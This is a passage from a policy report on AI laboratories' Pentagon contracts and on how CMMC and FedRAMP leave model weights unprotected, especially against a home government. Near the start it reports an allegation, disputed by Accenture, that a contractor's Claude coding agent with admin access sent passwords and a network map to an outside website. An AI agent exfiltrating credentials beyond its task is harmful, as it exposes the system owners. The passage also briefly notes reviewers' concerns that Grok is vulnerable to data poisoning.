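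The change is larger if the threat model includes the home government as an attacker. If an agency wanted to retrain Claude to help with a task that Anthropic has forbidden, and a copy was already on a government system, an official could ask a contractor's administrator for the file. This would not set off Anthropic's alarms, and the administrator deciding whether to refuse would work for a company that depends on government business. There is no public evidence that any agency has done this, and the contracts may forbid it, but Anthropic would have difficulty finding out if one did.

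An allegation reported in October 2026 shows how much can depend on one contractor's credentials. According to a WIRED investigation summarized by IBTimes UK, an Accenture contractor connected a personal Claude coding agent to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. The system was unclassified and connected to the internet. The same leak could not occur directly on an isolated network, but that network would depend just as much on a contractor's honesty and care.

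A laboratory can rely less on trusting administrators by encrypting the weights so that only approved hardware can decrypt them while the model runs. An administrator who copied the file would then gain little. The partners' announcements do not mention this measure. Encryption would protect Anthropic from the government only if someone other than the government or its contractors controlled the keys.

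### Reasons for the deal and objections to it

The partnership gave Anthropic a faster route onto classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting rules had an advantage, and Palantir's system was among those the government had vetted most strictly. Anthropic did not receive its own authorization for the Pentagon's unclassified cloud levels until June 2025. Its head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, said Claude would help officials analyze large volumes of data quickly and make better decisions. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut a two-week process to three hours, and he promised the government a similar advantage. AWS wanted to offer public-sector customers a wider choice of services.

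Anthropic has also given a strategic reason. When it formed the advisory council, it described public-sector work as essential to keeping the United States and allied democracies ahead in AI. On this view, refusing to supply these governments would leave the technology to less careful companies or rival states.

Some people in the AI safety community objected in 2024 that Anthropic could not guarantee how agencies would use Claude on Amazon hardware that it neither controlled nor inspected. Later court evidence supports this objection. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. A contract can restrain a customer without technical enforcement, but only weakly when the supplier cannot detect a breach. The Pentagon fought hard to remove two of the restrictions, which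 suggests that it did not regard them as empty.

Critics also dismissed Anthropic's interest in an agency's "willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue" as lip service. This is only one of five criteria, which also include legal powers and independent oversight, but Anthropic does not explain how it weighs them or what would lead it to withdraw an exception. Withdrawing one would have limited effect anyway, because Anthropic cannot switch the model off.

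Critics also made the broader complaint that Anthropic now seemed to care more about accidental harm from AI than about harm its users intend. Defenders answered that the company had kept explicit bans, and that compromising on some uses does not mean accepting every use short of a red line. That was a fair answer in 2024, because the exceptions covered little more than intelligence analysis. It became less convincing once the terms allowed offensive cyber operations.

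### Access, security, naming and money

The government gained a working copy of Claude on systems that Anthropic does not control. This arrangement is closer to OpenAI's at Los Alamos than to OpenAI's cloud service for the Pentagon. In October 2026, Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). His statement is about which model the military uses and does not establish whether the old copies still exist.

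The announcements of the partnership, Claude Gov and the council describe uses, testing and people, but no change in how Anthropic protects its weights. The ASL-2 limit links the exceptions to the company's safety policy, but it governs which models an agency may receive and does not address who might steal them. Anthropic did not give a safety level when it introduced Claude Gov.

In these documents, Anthropic treats government agencies as customers who might misuse Claude. Its criteria on legal powers and democratic oversight would make little sense otherwise. It does not name any American agency that might steal the model, even though its own evidence shows that it could not monitor the copy on classified networks.

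Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon did not announce a price for their partnership in 2024. Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon in 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, and the company offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, it gave up more revenue than the Pentagon agreement could have brought in.

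## The 2025 Pentagon contracts, Google and xAI

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed a $200 million agreement with Anthropic and others with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Within a year, it had made it a standard demand that developers allow all lawful uses of their models, and had announced classified agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not Anthropic. Google had dropped an old pledge against weapons work before it accepted those terms, and xAI had offered custom models for national security from the start.

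### Four agreements with the same ceiling

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon, awarded the contracts. It signed with OpenAI first, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) then listed Anthropic, Google's public-sector subsidiary and AIQ Phase LLC. On the same day, CDAO (2025) named xAI among its four suppliers and did not mention AIQ Phase, so xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

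All four contracts are other transaction agreements for prototypes, a flexible contract type that leaves many terms to negotiation, and each has a stated value of $200 million. The public work statements are one sentence long and nearly identical. They require the company to develop prototype AI capabilities for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and administration. The CDAO added that it wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out several steps with limited supervision. None of these texts specifies where the models will run or whether the military may keep a copy.

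The companies described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) emphasized health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defense, and said that every use must follow its usage policies. It did not mention warfighting, which is half of the Pentagon's description. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025) offered Google's data centers and specialized AI chips as well as its models. xAI (2025) promised custom models, engineers with security clearances and, soon, versions for classified systems.

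Anthropic planned to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning that it would train a model further on military data. The new version may reveal some of that data, so the Pentagon would have good reason to keep the weights on its own systems. A laboratory that agrees to such work may therefore create a copy of its model that it cannot easily take back.

### Why a ceiling is not revenue

At signing, the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 to each of the four companies, about 1 percent of each contract's ceiling. The four agreements were worth up to $800 million in total, of which the Pentagon had committed about $8 million.

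The amount obligated to OpenAI had barely changed nine months later. *HQ08832590012*, the agreement's page in the HigherGov contract database, listed $2.0 million in total obligations on 31 March 2026. The Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the potential value by one dollar. The pages for Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*) show only the initial sum, but their information dates from August 2025.

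These figures do not include everything the Pentagon spends on the laboratories' models. The CDAO also gives military staff access to commercial models through other platforms, including an Army system and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military planning and intelligence. Classified orders may not appear in a public database. A successful prototype can also lead to a much larger production contract without a new competition.

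A laboratory might therefore tolerate a lot from the Pentagon for the sake of future sales, even if its first agreement brought in only $2 million. But those sales may not happen, and the $200 million ceiling is a poor estimate of their value.

### Google's pledge against weapons and surveillance

Google had a longer history of conflict over military work than the other three companies. In 2018, employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the list in February 2025, five months before the CDAO agreement. In the revised principles, Google commits to human oversight and to respecting widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer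 rules out particular uses.

Google's old pledge allowed some military work. The company had said in 2018 that it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, so it could probably have supplied an office assistant to the Pentagon without changing the pledge. An agreement covering every lawful use would have been much harder to reconcile with the pledge, because the law permits the military to develop weapons. Google dropped the pledge before the Pentagon made all lawful uses a standard requirement, but the dates alone do not establish that it did so to win Pentagon work.

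### GenAI.mil and its users

Google's first large role came with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI tools. Lawfare reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its model. Everyone working for the Pentagon, including contractors, could use it to write documents and do research. The platform may handle controlled unclassified information, which needs protection but is not secret.

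By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and created hundreds of thousands of AI agents, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. These numbers don't measure how useful the platform was. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said he could not build agents on the platform or connect it to his email. He said that with a private Claude subscription at home, he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

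He said in his complaint that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. An ordinary user therefore types into an interface and has no access to the weights. This gives the government much less access than it has with the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, although the Pentagon has not published who administers the machines behind the interface.

Google could also supply Google Distributed Cloud, which can run without a connection to Google or the internet. Kelly noted that it was already authorized for Secret and Top Secret work. If the Pentagon ran Gemini on that system at its own site, Google would probably have as little control over the copy as Anthropic had on Palantir's classified system. The Pentagon and Google have not disclosed whether their classified agreement works this way.

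### xAI's late addition to the list

*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Warren's office, quotes a former contracting official who said that xAI's July contract "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had considered other companies for months. A second publication from her office, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), cites reports that xAI had not been under consideration before March 2025. Its title refers to antisemitic posts that Grok, xAI's chatbot, made shortly before the award.

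Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked whether Elon Musk had received special treatment. Musk had been a special government employee earlier that year, with access to sensitive contracting and national security data. The evidence for favoritism is circumstantial. HigherGov lists the agreement as openly competed, but doesn't say how many bidders there were or how the Pentagon compared them.

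In January 2026, Hegseth announced at SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, that Grok would join Gemini on the Pentagon's network. SpaceX acquired xAI soon afterward. In a letter of 9 February published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026), six Democratic senators asked whether X, Musk's social network, or any other outside party would see what military staff typed into Grok. They also asked how the Pentagon would handle possible access to those records by SpaceX, already a defense contractor.

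By late February, xAI had reportedly agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. In a letter the following month, Warren (2026) collected reports of objections from inside the government:

- The National Security Agency had carried out a classified review and found security concerns that were specific to Grok.
- People who had reviewed Grok for government use found it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
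- The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had circulated warnings about Grok and then stepped down, partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought.

Warren took these claims from a Wall Street Journal report that relied largely on unnamed sources, and the NSA has not published its review. As Warren described them, the agencies' concerns were about how the model behaved and whether it might leak information or absorb bad data. They do not establish that xAI protected its weights poorly.

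If the reports are accurate, the Pentagon reached an agreement on classified use while concerns from its own signals intelligence agency were unresolved. It may have required fixes that it did not publish, and Warren asked for evidence of them. Without that evidence, the award gives little support to the idea that supplying the military forces a laboratory to improve its defenses.

The NSA review also gave the US government knowledge of an American supplier's weaknesses. A laboratory that considered the NSA a possible attacker would want to know how deeply the reviewers could examine the model and who would receive their results. Warren, by contrast, asked what Grok might expose about the government.

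### From the January strategy to a standard clause

The rules for all four suppliers changed on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed a new AI strategy, one of three memoranda issued that day (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). The Department of War (2026) presents the strategy as a way to speed up "America's Military AI Dominance". The department's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* describes seven priority projects, including swarms of AI-controlled machines, software agents for managing battles and wider use of GenAI.mil.

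Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy's section on "responsible AI" told the undersecretary for research and engineering to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. That period ended on 8 July. Under this rule, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon already applies to force in general. The same section told the military not to use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, so the Pentagon was also setting conditions on how laboratories train the models it buys.

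The rule changed the starting point of negotiations. In 2025, OpenAI could announce that Pentagon projects had to comply with its usage policies, and Anthropic's partners accepted a list of forbidden uses. From January 2026, the rule required Pentagon officials to obtain a clause that made such lists unnecessary. A laboratory that wanted an exception had to persuade them to depart from official policy.

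The Pentagon argued that software for defense must be available for every lawful purpose. On this view, Congress, the courts and the military's own rules set the limits, and a private company should not add its own. An elected government can plausibly claim more authority than a company's board over how soldiers work. A commander also cannot rely on a tool whose supplier might object in the middle of an operation.

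Warren objects that the law leaves too much open. In a letter of 6 July, Warren (2026) wrote that no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in warfare, and that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Limiting use to what is "lawful" therefore offers little protection where Congress has not legislated. The new clause removed usage policies that had covered some of these gaps, and no legislation has replaced them.

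The clause weakens one motive for intrusion, because an agency no longer needs to steal a model to escape the usage policy. But the clause governs use, and does not by itself entitle the Pentagon to hold the weights, retrain the model or demand a version that refuses fewer requests.

### Google's classified agreement and the list of eight

The classified agreements followed within months. xAI's was reported first, on 23 February, and OpenAI announced its own four days later. Google's followed in April. Google's agreement allows the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

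Google presented the agreement as consistent with limits on military AI, and a spokesperson told Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026) that the company remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Critics replied that these commitments rested on contract language that was not legally binding. The statement partly supports the critics, since the spokesperson described what people should not do with AI but did not claim that the contract forbids it. Only the full contract could settle the matter, and neither Google nor the Pentagon has published it.

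Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle within hours. The first seven were SpaceX (which now included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Reflection. Warren pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

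The announcement covers systems at IL6 and "Impact Level 7", which the Pentagon did not define there but which apparently refers to work classified above Secret. Of the eight companies, OpenAI and xAI mainly develop models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are better known for the clouds that run other companies' models. A laboratory's model could therefore run on a competitor's machines, as Claude did on Amazon's. The Pentagon did not explain in the announcement which arrangement applies to which model.

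The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use", a third wording after the strategy's "any lawful use" and the purposes named in the OpenAI and Google agreements. The differences may be trivial, or one company may have negotiated a narrower clause. Warren asked Hegseth for the text of all eight agreements and an explanation of any variations. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic, which had rejected the all-lawful-uses requirement.

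Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for the contracts, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading company changes so often. That is a sensible reason to buy from several companies, but doing so also strengthens the Pentagon's position, because it can replace any supplier that insists on a restriction. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

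Michael also said that military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had an interest in praising the replacements, but his account indicates that the military was by then using OpenAI's and xAI's models under the classified agreements, whereas Grok and ChatGPT had only recently become available on GenAI.mil.

### What the four laboratories gave up and kept

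The table compares the laboratories' published positions on military use up to autumn 2026. It leaves out limits that may exist only in unpublished contracts.

| Laboratory | Restrictions dropped or loosened | Restrictions kept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on military use, in January 2024; accepted "all lawful purposes" in February 2026 | General ban on developing weapons; three red lines, two of them tied to the government's own rules; control of the safety filters |
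| Anthropic | Limits on foreign intelligence analysis and, later, offensive cyber operations, for selected customers | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which cost it its Pentagon work |
| Google | Pledge against weapons and some surveillance, in February 2025; accepted "any lawful government purpose" in 2026 | A public position against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
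| xAI | None announced with its government products; accepted lawful operational use in 2026 | None announced with its government products |

Google's written policy changed the most, from a list of forbidden applications to a statement of what the company believes. OpenAI gave up less, because it runs the filters itself and published some contract language. Both companies claim the same red lines, but outsiders can check OpenAI's against the published language. xAI had few public restrictions to give up, so its acceptance of the clause is weaker evidence of how much pressure the Pentagon applied.

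Accepting the Pentagon's terms can also alienate other customers. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho note reports that users uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal, while Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. A laboratory with a consumer business may therefore have some reason to keep limits that the military dislikes. Google, which sells many other products, and xAI, which markets Grok as unfiltered, may have less reason to do so.

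### Access, security and money at Google and xAI

Google gave the government an interface on GenAI.mil and broad rights of use on classified networks. It may also have handed over Gemini's weights, depending on where the model runs on those networks, which remains undisclosed. The security authorizations that Kelly advertised in July 2025 predate the CDAO agreement, so that agreement cannot have caused them, although earlier government business may have. Google's statements about these contracts describe no new protection for its weights.

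Those statements also don't mention the US government as a possible intruder. The closest is the spokesperson's remark about domestic mass surveillance, which treats the government as a customer that might misuse what it buys. Google would also lose very little revenue if the CDAO agreement ended. Even the full $200 million ceiling is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024. A dispute could also affect Google's business with other military customers, including the Navy and the Air Force, but Google can still disagree with the Pentagon more easily than a company that depends on government work.

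xAI is harder to assess because it has published less. It offered the government custom models and engineers with clearances, and later agreed to classified use, but the public record does not show who holds the weights or who can alter them. Its 2025 announcement describes products and patriotic aims without mentioning how it secures its models or which attackers it expects. The reported concerns about Grok came from government reviewers, and xAI has not published an account of any changes it made in response.

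The merger gave xAI more reason to stay on good terms with the government. As a separate company, xAI could have left its agreement, which had $2 million obligated, at little financial cost. It now belongs to SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite services to the military. If xAI refused a Pentagon demand or publicly described an American agency as a threat, SpaceX's managers would have to consider the effect on those contracts too.

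## The attackers that CMMC and FedRAMP assume

Companies that sell to the Pentagon must follow security rules, which could push a laboratory to defend its models better than it otherwise would. The two most important schemes are the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which applies to a supplier's own computers when they hold government information, and FedRAMP, which applies to cloud services that federal agencies use. Both exist to protect the government's information, so a laboratory can satisfy both and still keep its most valuable file, the model weights, on machines that no assessor has examined.

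### The three levels of CMMC

For years, the Pentagon mostly took its suppliers' word that they met its security standards. It announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from this "self-attestation" model, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the final rule that set up the current scheme. By then the Pentagon's assessors had examined only 357 companies and other entities. A companion rule in September 2025 made CMMC levels a condition of winning contracts.

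CMMC protects two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is non-public material that the government provides or a company produces for it under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive and includes many technical drawings and specifications. The table summarizes the levels as of June 2026 in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the government's online version of the rule.

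| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171 | The supplier or an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most critical programs | Level 2 plus 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172 | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years |

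Both control sets come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. SP 800-171 covers routine security work, such as limiting who can log in, monitoring systems and responding to incidents. The requirements added from SP 800-172 are more demanding. A Level 3 supplier must run a security operations center around the clock, test its defenses with simulated attacks at least once a year, and search its networks for intruders that its existing controls have missed. It must also isolate systems from one another and verify cryptographically that nobody has altered essential software.

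A supplier can receive conditional CMMC Level 2 status if it meets at least 80 percent of the requirements and the rule allows it to postpone the rest. It then has 180 days to meet them.

### The second phase did not begin

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC over several years. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on suppliers' self-assessments. In Phase 2, due to begin on 10 November 2026, the Pentagon intended to require private assessors for many contracts involving CUI and to let program offices start demanding Level 3.

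Phase 2 did not begin on that date because the Department of War had suspended it with immediate effect in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published on 13 July. Small suppliers had complained that compliance cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. The head of one five-person company told the hearing he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

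During the pause, Pentagon officials may ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2. According to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*, they may not require a private assessor or a Level 3 assessment, and must remove such requirements from existing contracts. The Pentagon has therefore suspended Level 3, the only part of CMMC aimed at highly capable attackers. RAND used CMMC's top level as a benchmark for its own middle security level, SL3, but in late 2026 no Pentagon program office could require a laboratory to meet that CMMC level.

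A standard contract clause still requires suppliers that hold sensitive defense information to follow SP 800-171, as Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification* explains. The Pentagon also still carries out some assessments itself.

On 3 November 2026, the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which it had accused of claiming payment while knowing that they did not meet security requirements in their contracts. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations included inaccurate assessments, missing security plans and the storage of defense documents with a cloud provider whose security the companies had not verified. The government did not allege a specific attack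 or data breach. A laboratory's lawyers would conclude that an inaccurate self-assessment can cost money even if nobody steals anything, but only where the contract imposes a requirement.

### The threat model inside the CMMC rule

The parts of a threat model are scattered through the CMMC rule. The asset is government information, and one of the rule's stated aims is to "safeguard nonpublic, unclassified information that supports and enables the warfighter". When officials choose a CMMC level for a contract, they consider how critical the military capability is, how likely the government's information is to be lost, and what would follow if someone exploited a weakness. The listed factors do not include the value of the supplier's own property.

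The most capable attacker in the rule is the "advanced persistent threat", which it defines as "an adversary that possesses sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". Such an attacker combines computer intrusion with physical access and deception, keeps trying over a long period and adapts to the defenses it meets. The definition best fits a foreign intelligence service but could also fit a well-organized criminal group. It does not name a country or require the attacker to be foreign, so read literally it would also include the NSA.

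In practice, the CMMC rule does not treat the U.S. government as a possible attacker, because it gives the Pentagon tasks that a company would not give a suspected intruder. Pentagon staff carry out the Level 3 assessments, and the Pentagon fills in details left blank in some Level 3 requirements, such as how often to repeat a measure. A supplier must also use threat intelligence "from open or commercial sources, and any DoD-provided sources" to guide its defenses. Pentagon warnings may be very useful against a Chinese or Russian operation, but they are unlikely to describe the methods of an American one.

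Trusting the government is reasonable for the information CMMC was designed to protect, because the government already owns or controls that information and so cannot steal it from a supplier in any ordinary sense. But a laboratory's weights belong to the company, and the government has only the access that a contract or the law gives it. Applying the same scheme to weights would mean trusting the government even though it may want something the laboratory has refused to provide.

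### FedRAMP's categories and the Pentagon's Impact Levels

FedRAMP sorts cloud services by how much harm a security failure would do. In the Low category, the loss or corruption of the information, or loss of access to it, would have a limited effect on the agency and the people it serves. The effect would be serious at Moderate and severe or catastrophic at High. Each category has a baseline of controls from NIST SP 800-53, with 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High.

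A higher category therefore reflects more sensitive government information, whereas RAND's scale starts from the strength of the attacker. The two can differ widely for an AI model. If an agency uses a chatbot only to summarize public web pages, a leak of its data would do little harm, and the Low category could be enough. But the chatbot's weights might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and be valuable enough to justify a major intelligence operation to steal them.

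FedRAMP's assumptions about attackers come largely from NIST, whose SP 800-53 lists hostile attacks, human errors and "foreign intelligence entities" among the dangers its controls address. The word "foreign" is easy to overlook because the catalog was written for federal agencies, which have no reason to treat their own government as an enemy. The approval process also relies on trust in the government. On the traditional route, an agency sponsors the service, an independent assessor tests it, and a federal official decides whether the remaining risk to the government is acceptable.

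FedRAMP introduced a faster route, called 20x, in 2025. Instead of writing hundreds of pages about each control, the provider demonstrates a shorter list of security outcomes, with automated evidence wherever possible. The first services to use 20x did not need an agency sponsor. FedRAMP also gave priority to conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely, which made the route attractive to laboratories. Automated evidence can reveal within days a change that an annual document review would miss. But 20x changes only how a provider proves that its service is secure, not whose losses count.

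The Pentagon builds its Impact Levels on FedRAMP and adds military requirements. IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, IL4 covers CUI, IL5 covers more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers Secret information. At the higher levels, the Pentagon sets stricter rules for where the machines are located, how military data is separated from other customers' data, and who may administer the system. These rules make foreign theft harder. They also give people approved by the US government more control over the system, which is a benefit or a weakness depending on which attackers the laboratory wants to stop.

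The CMMC rule requires a supplier that keeps controlled unclassified information in another company's cloud to use a service that has a FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or higher, or that meets equivalent requirements. In the ILC settlement, the government alleged that the companies had failed to check whether their cloud service met this requirement.

### Following one file of weights

A laboratory might train a commercial model on its own computers, using public and licensed data but no government data. After training, a thief could target either the original weights, which stay on the training cluster, or the copy that the laboratory places in a FedRAMP-authorized cloud to serve federal agencies.

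Under CMMC, the treatment of the original depends on four points.

1. The weights are not CUI. The federal definition of CUI excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, if the information did not come from the government and nobody produced it for the government. A commercial model trained without government data fits that exclusion.
2. The cluster does not handle government information. CMMC applies to contractor systems that process, store or transmit it, and this one does none of these things.
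3. Some shared equipment may be covered. If one set of servers controls logins for both the training cluster and a system that holds CUI, those servers protect the CUI and fall within the assessment.
4. A connection to a covered system could bring in the cluster itself. CMMC extends to systems that are "not logically or physically isolated" from those that handle CUI. If the laboratory separates the cluster properly, it becomes an out-of-scope asset.

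Because every machine within an assessment adds work, a laboratory can save money by separating its training cluster from its government business. The separation may be good security, because an intruder who breaks into the government systems cannot simply move to the cluster. But it also means that an assessor never asks how many employees can copy the weights, or how quickly that much data could leave the building.

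FedRAMP treats the two files differently. An assessor examines everything within the "authorization boundary", the set of components that make up the cloud service. The copy used to answer agencies' requests is inside the boundary, so the encryption, access and monitoring controls apply to it. The training cluster is normally outside, unless the service needs it to run. Impact Level authorizations work the same way because they also cover a particular service.

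The table extends the example to two other copies that a defense supplier might make.

| Copy of the weights | CMMC | FedRAMP or Impact Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Original on an isolated training cluster | Not covered | Normally outside the boundary |
| Copy in the cloud service for agencies | Usually not the governing scheme | Covered as part of the service |
| Version trained further on CUI, on the laboratory's own machines | The machines are covered while they handle CUI | Applies only if the work moves to a cloud |
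| Copy on a classified government network | Not covered, since CMMC applies to unclassified contractor systems | IL6 if a commercial cloud hosts it; otherwise the network's own rules |

The third row matters for Anthropic, which planned in 2025 to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data. If the data were CUI, the computers used for training would need protection. The resulting weights may reproduce some of the data, but officials would have to decide whether that makes the whole file CUI. Even if they decided it did, the protection would cover the military version but not the commercial model it was built from.

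A thief could use the original model on the cluster about as well as the copy in the government cloud, so strict controls on the government copy offer little protection if the original is easier to reach. To protect the model, a laboratory has to secure every copy to a similar standard, which neither CMMC nor FedRAMP requires.

CMMC may not apply to a laboratory's Pentagon work. The rule exempts purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf items, which might include an ordinary software subscription. The four 2025 agreements were "other transaction" agreements, to which most standard procurement clauses do not automatically apply. Officials can still write security requirements into such agreements, and the instructions for the 2026 pause covered agreements as well as contracts. The Pentagon's published one-sentence descriptions of the four laboratories' work do not show whether their agreements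 include such requirements.

### Whose authorization a laboratory relies on

A laboratory can obtain its own authorization or run its model inside a service that already has one. The second route is quicker, and Anthropic used it to reach classified networks in 2024. The table lists the main routes that the companies and the Pentagon have announced, not current approvals. FedRAMP lists current approvals for civilian cloud services in its online Marketplace.

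| Laboratory | Unclassified government systems | Classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft's government cloud, with FedRAMP High approval since 2024; ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | o3 on a Los Alamos supercomputer; a Pentagon cloud agreement in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon's government cloud; authorization for the Pentagon's unclassified levels in June 2025 | Palantir's IL6 environment on Amazon's cloud, until the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in 2026 |
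| Google | Its own cloud; Gemini on GenAI.mil | Google Distributed Cloud, authorized for Secret and Top Secret work; a Pentagon agreement in 2026 |
| xAI | Grok on GenAI.mil | A Pentagon agreement in 2026, now through SpaceX |

An agreement with the Pentagon is separate from a security authorization. The eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for classified networks in May 2026 still need official approval for each system. The table also shows how much of the security work falls to other companies. When Claude ran in Palantir's environment, the approval covered Palantir's platform and Amazon's cloud, not the machines where Anthropic trained the model.

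Google is the exception because it owns both the cloud and the model. Its experience with strict government requirements in one part of the company could improve security in another, and the same engineers may work on both. A laboratory that rents an approved environment has less opportunity to learn from it.

The Pentagon is reconsidering how these approvals work. In a memorandum of 27 October 2026, Undersecretary Emil Michael asked an advisory board to study the use of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the board will examine whether several military and intelligence organizations could share one security authorization, and how vendors might reach customer data on those networks. A shared authorization would let more agencies use a model after a single approval. Better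 access for vendors could give laboratories some of the visibility that Anthropic lacked, but the study has not yet produced recommendations.

### Whether Congress has brought model weights into CMMC

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, and cites existing schemes such as CMMC as something to build on. This is the most promising way that CMMC could come to cover theft of weights, because an attacker can steal an AI system's model as well as the data it handles.

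An instruction to write a framework binds laboratories only once the Pentagon puts the framework into contracts. The CMMC rule in force in June 2026 still defined its scope by federal contract information and CUI. To cover the training cluster in the example, the Pentagon would have to treat a supplier's own weights as worth protecting because the military depends on the model, even if the weights contain no government information.

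The reform of CMMC is moving in a different direction. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half of the respondents supported the pause (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October. A witness at the November hearing said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI would do most to reduce the number of companies facing the costs of certification. That would help a small manufacturer that now protects a whole set of drawings because of one sensitive page. It would also limit CMMC more closely to government information, although the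 Pentagon would have to extend the program beyond such information to protect model weights.

The Pentagon could pursue both aims by imposing strict rules on a few AI suppliers and lighter ones on everyone else. Such rules would probably strengthen a laboratory against foreign intelligence services, but they would not require it to defend against its home government, since the Pentagon would write the requirements and judge compliance.

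### Compliance as a substitute for security

Critics of certification argue that it teaches companies to satisfy an assessor. The Pentagon adopted part of this argument when it suspended CMMC Phase 2 and promised to replace "bureaucratic compliance" with more resilient security, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Davies has since argued that CMMC relies too much on assessments at a single point in time. A company can prepare for one and let its standards slip afterward.

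A laboratory's security team has limited time, and a contract creates deadlines for protecting government information. If the team spends a year documenting controls on the government service, it may have less time to secure the training cluster. Managers who see an accurate certificate may also wrongly assume that somebody has checked the whole company.

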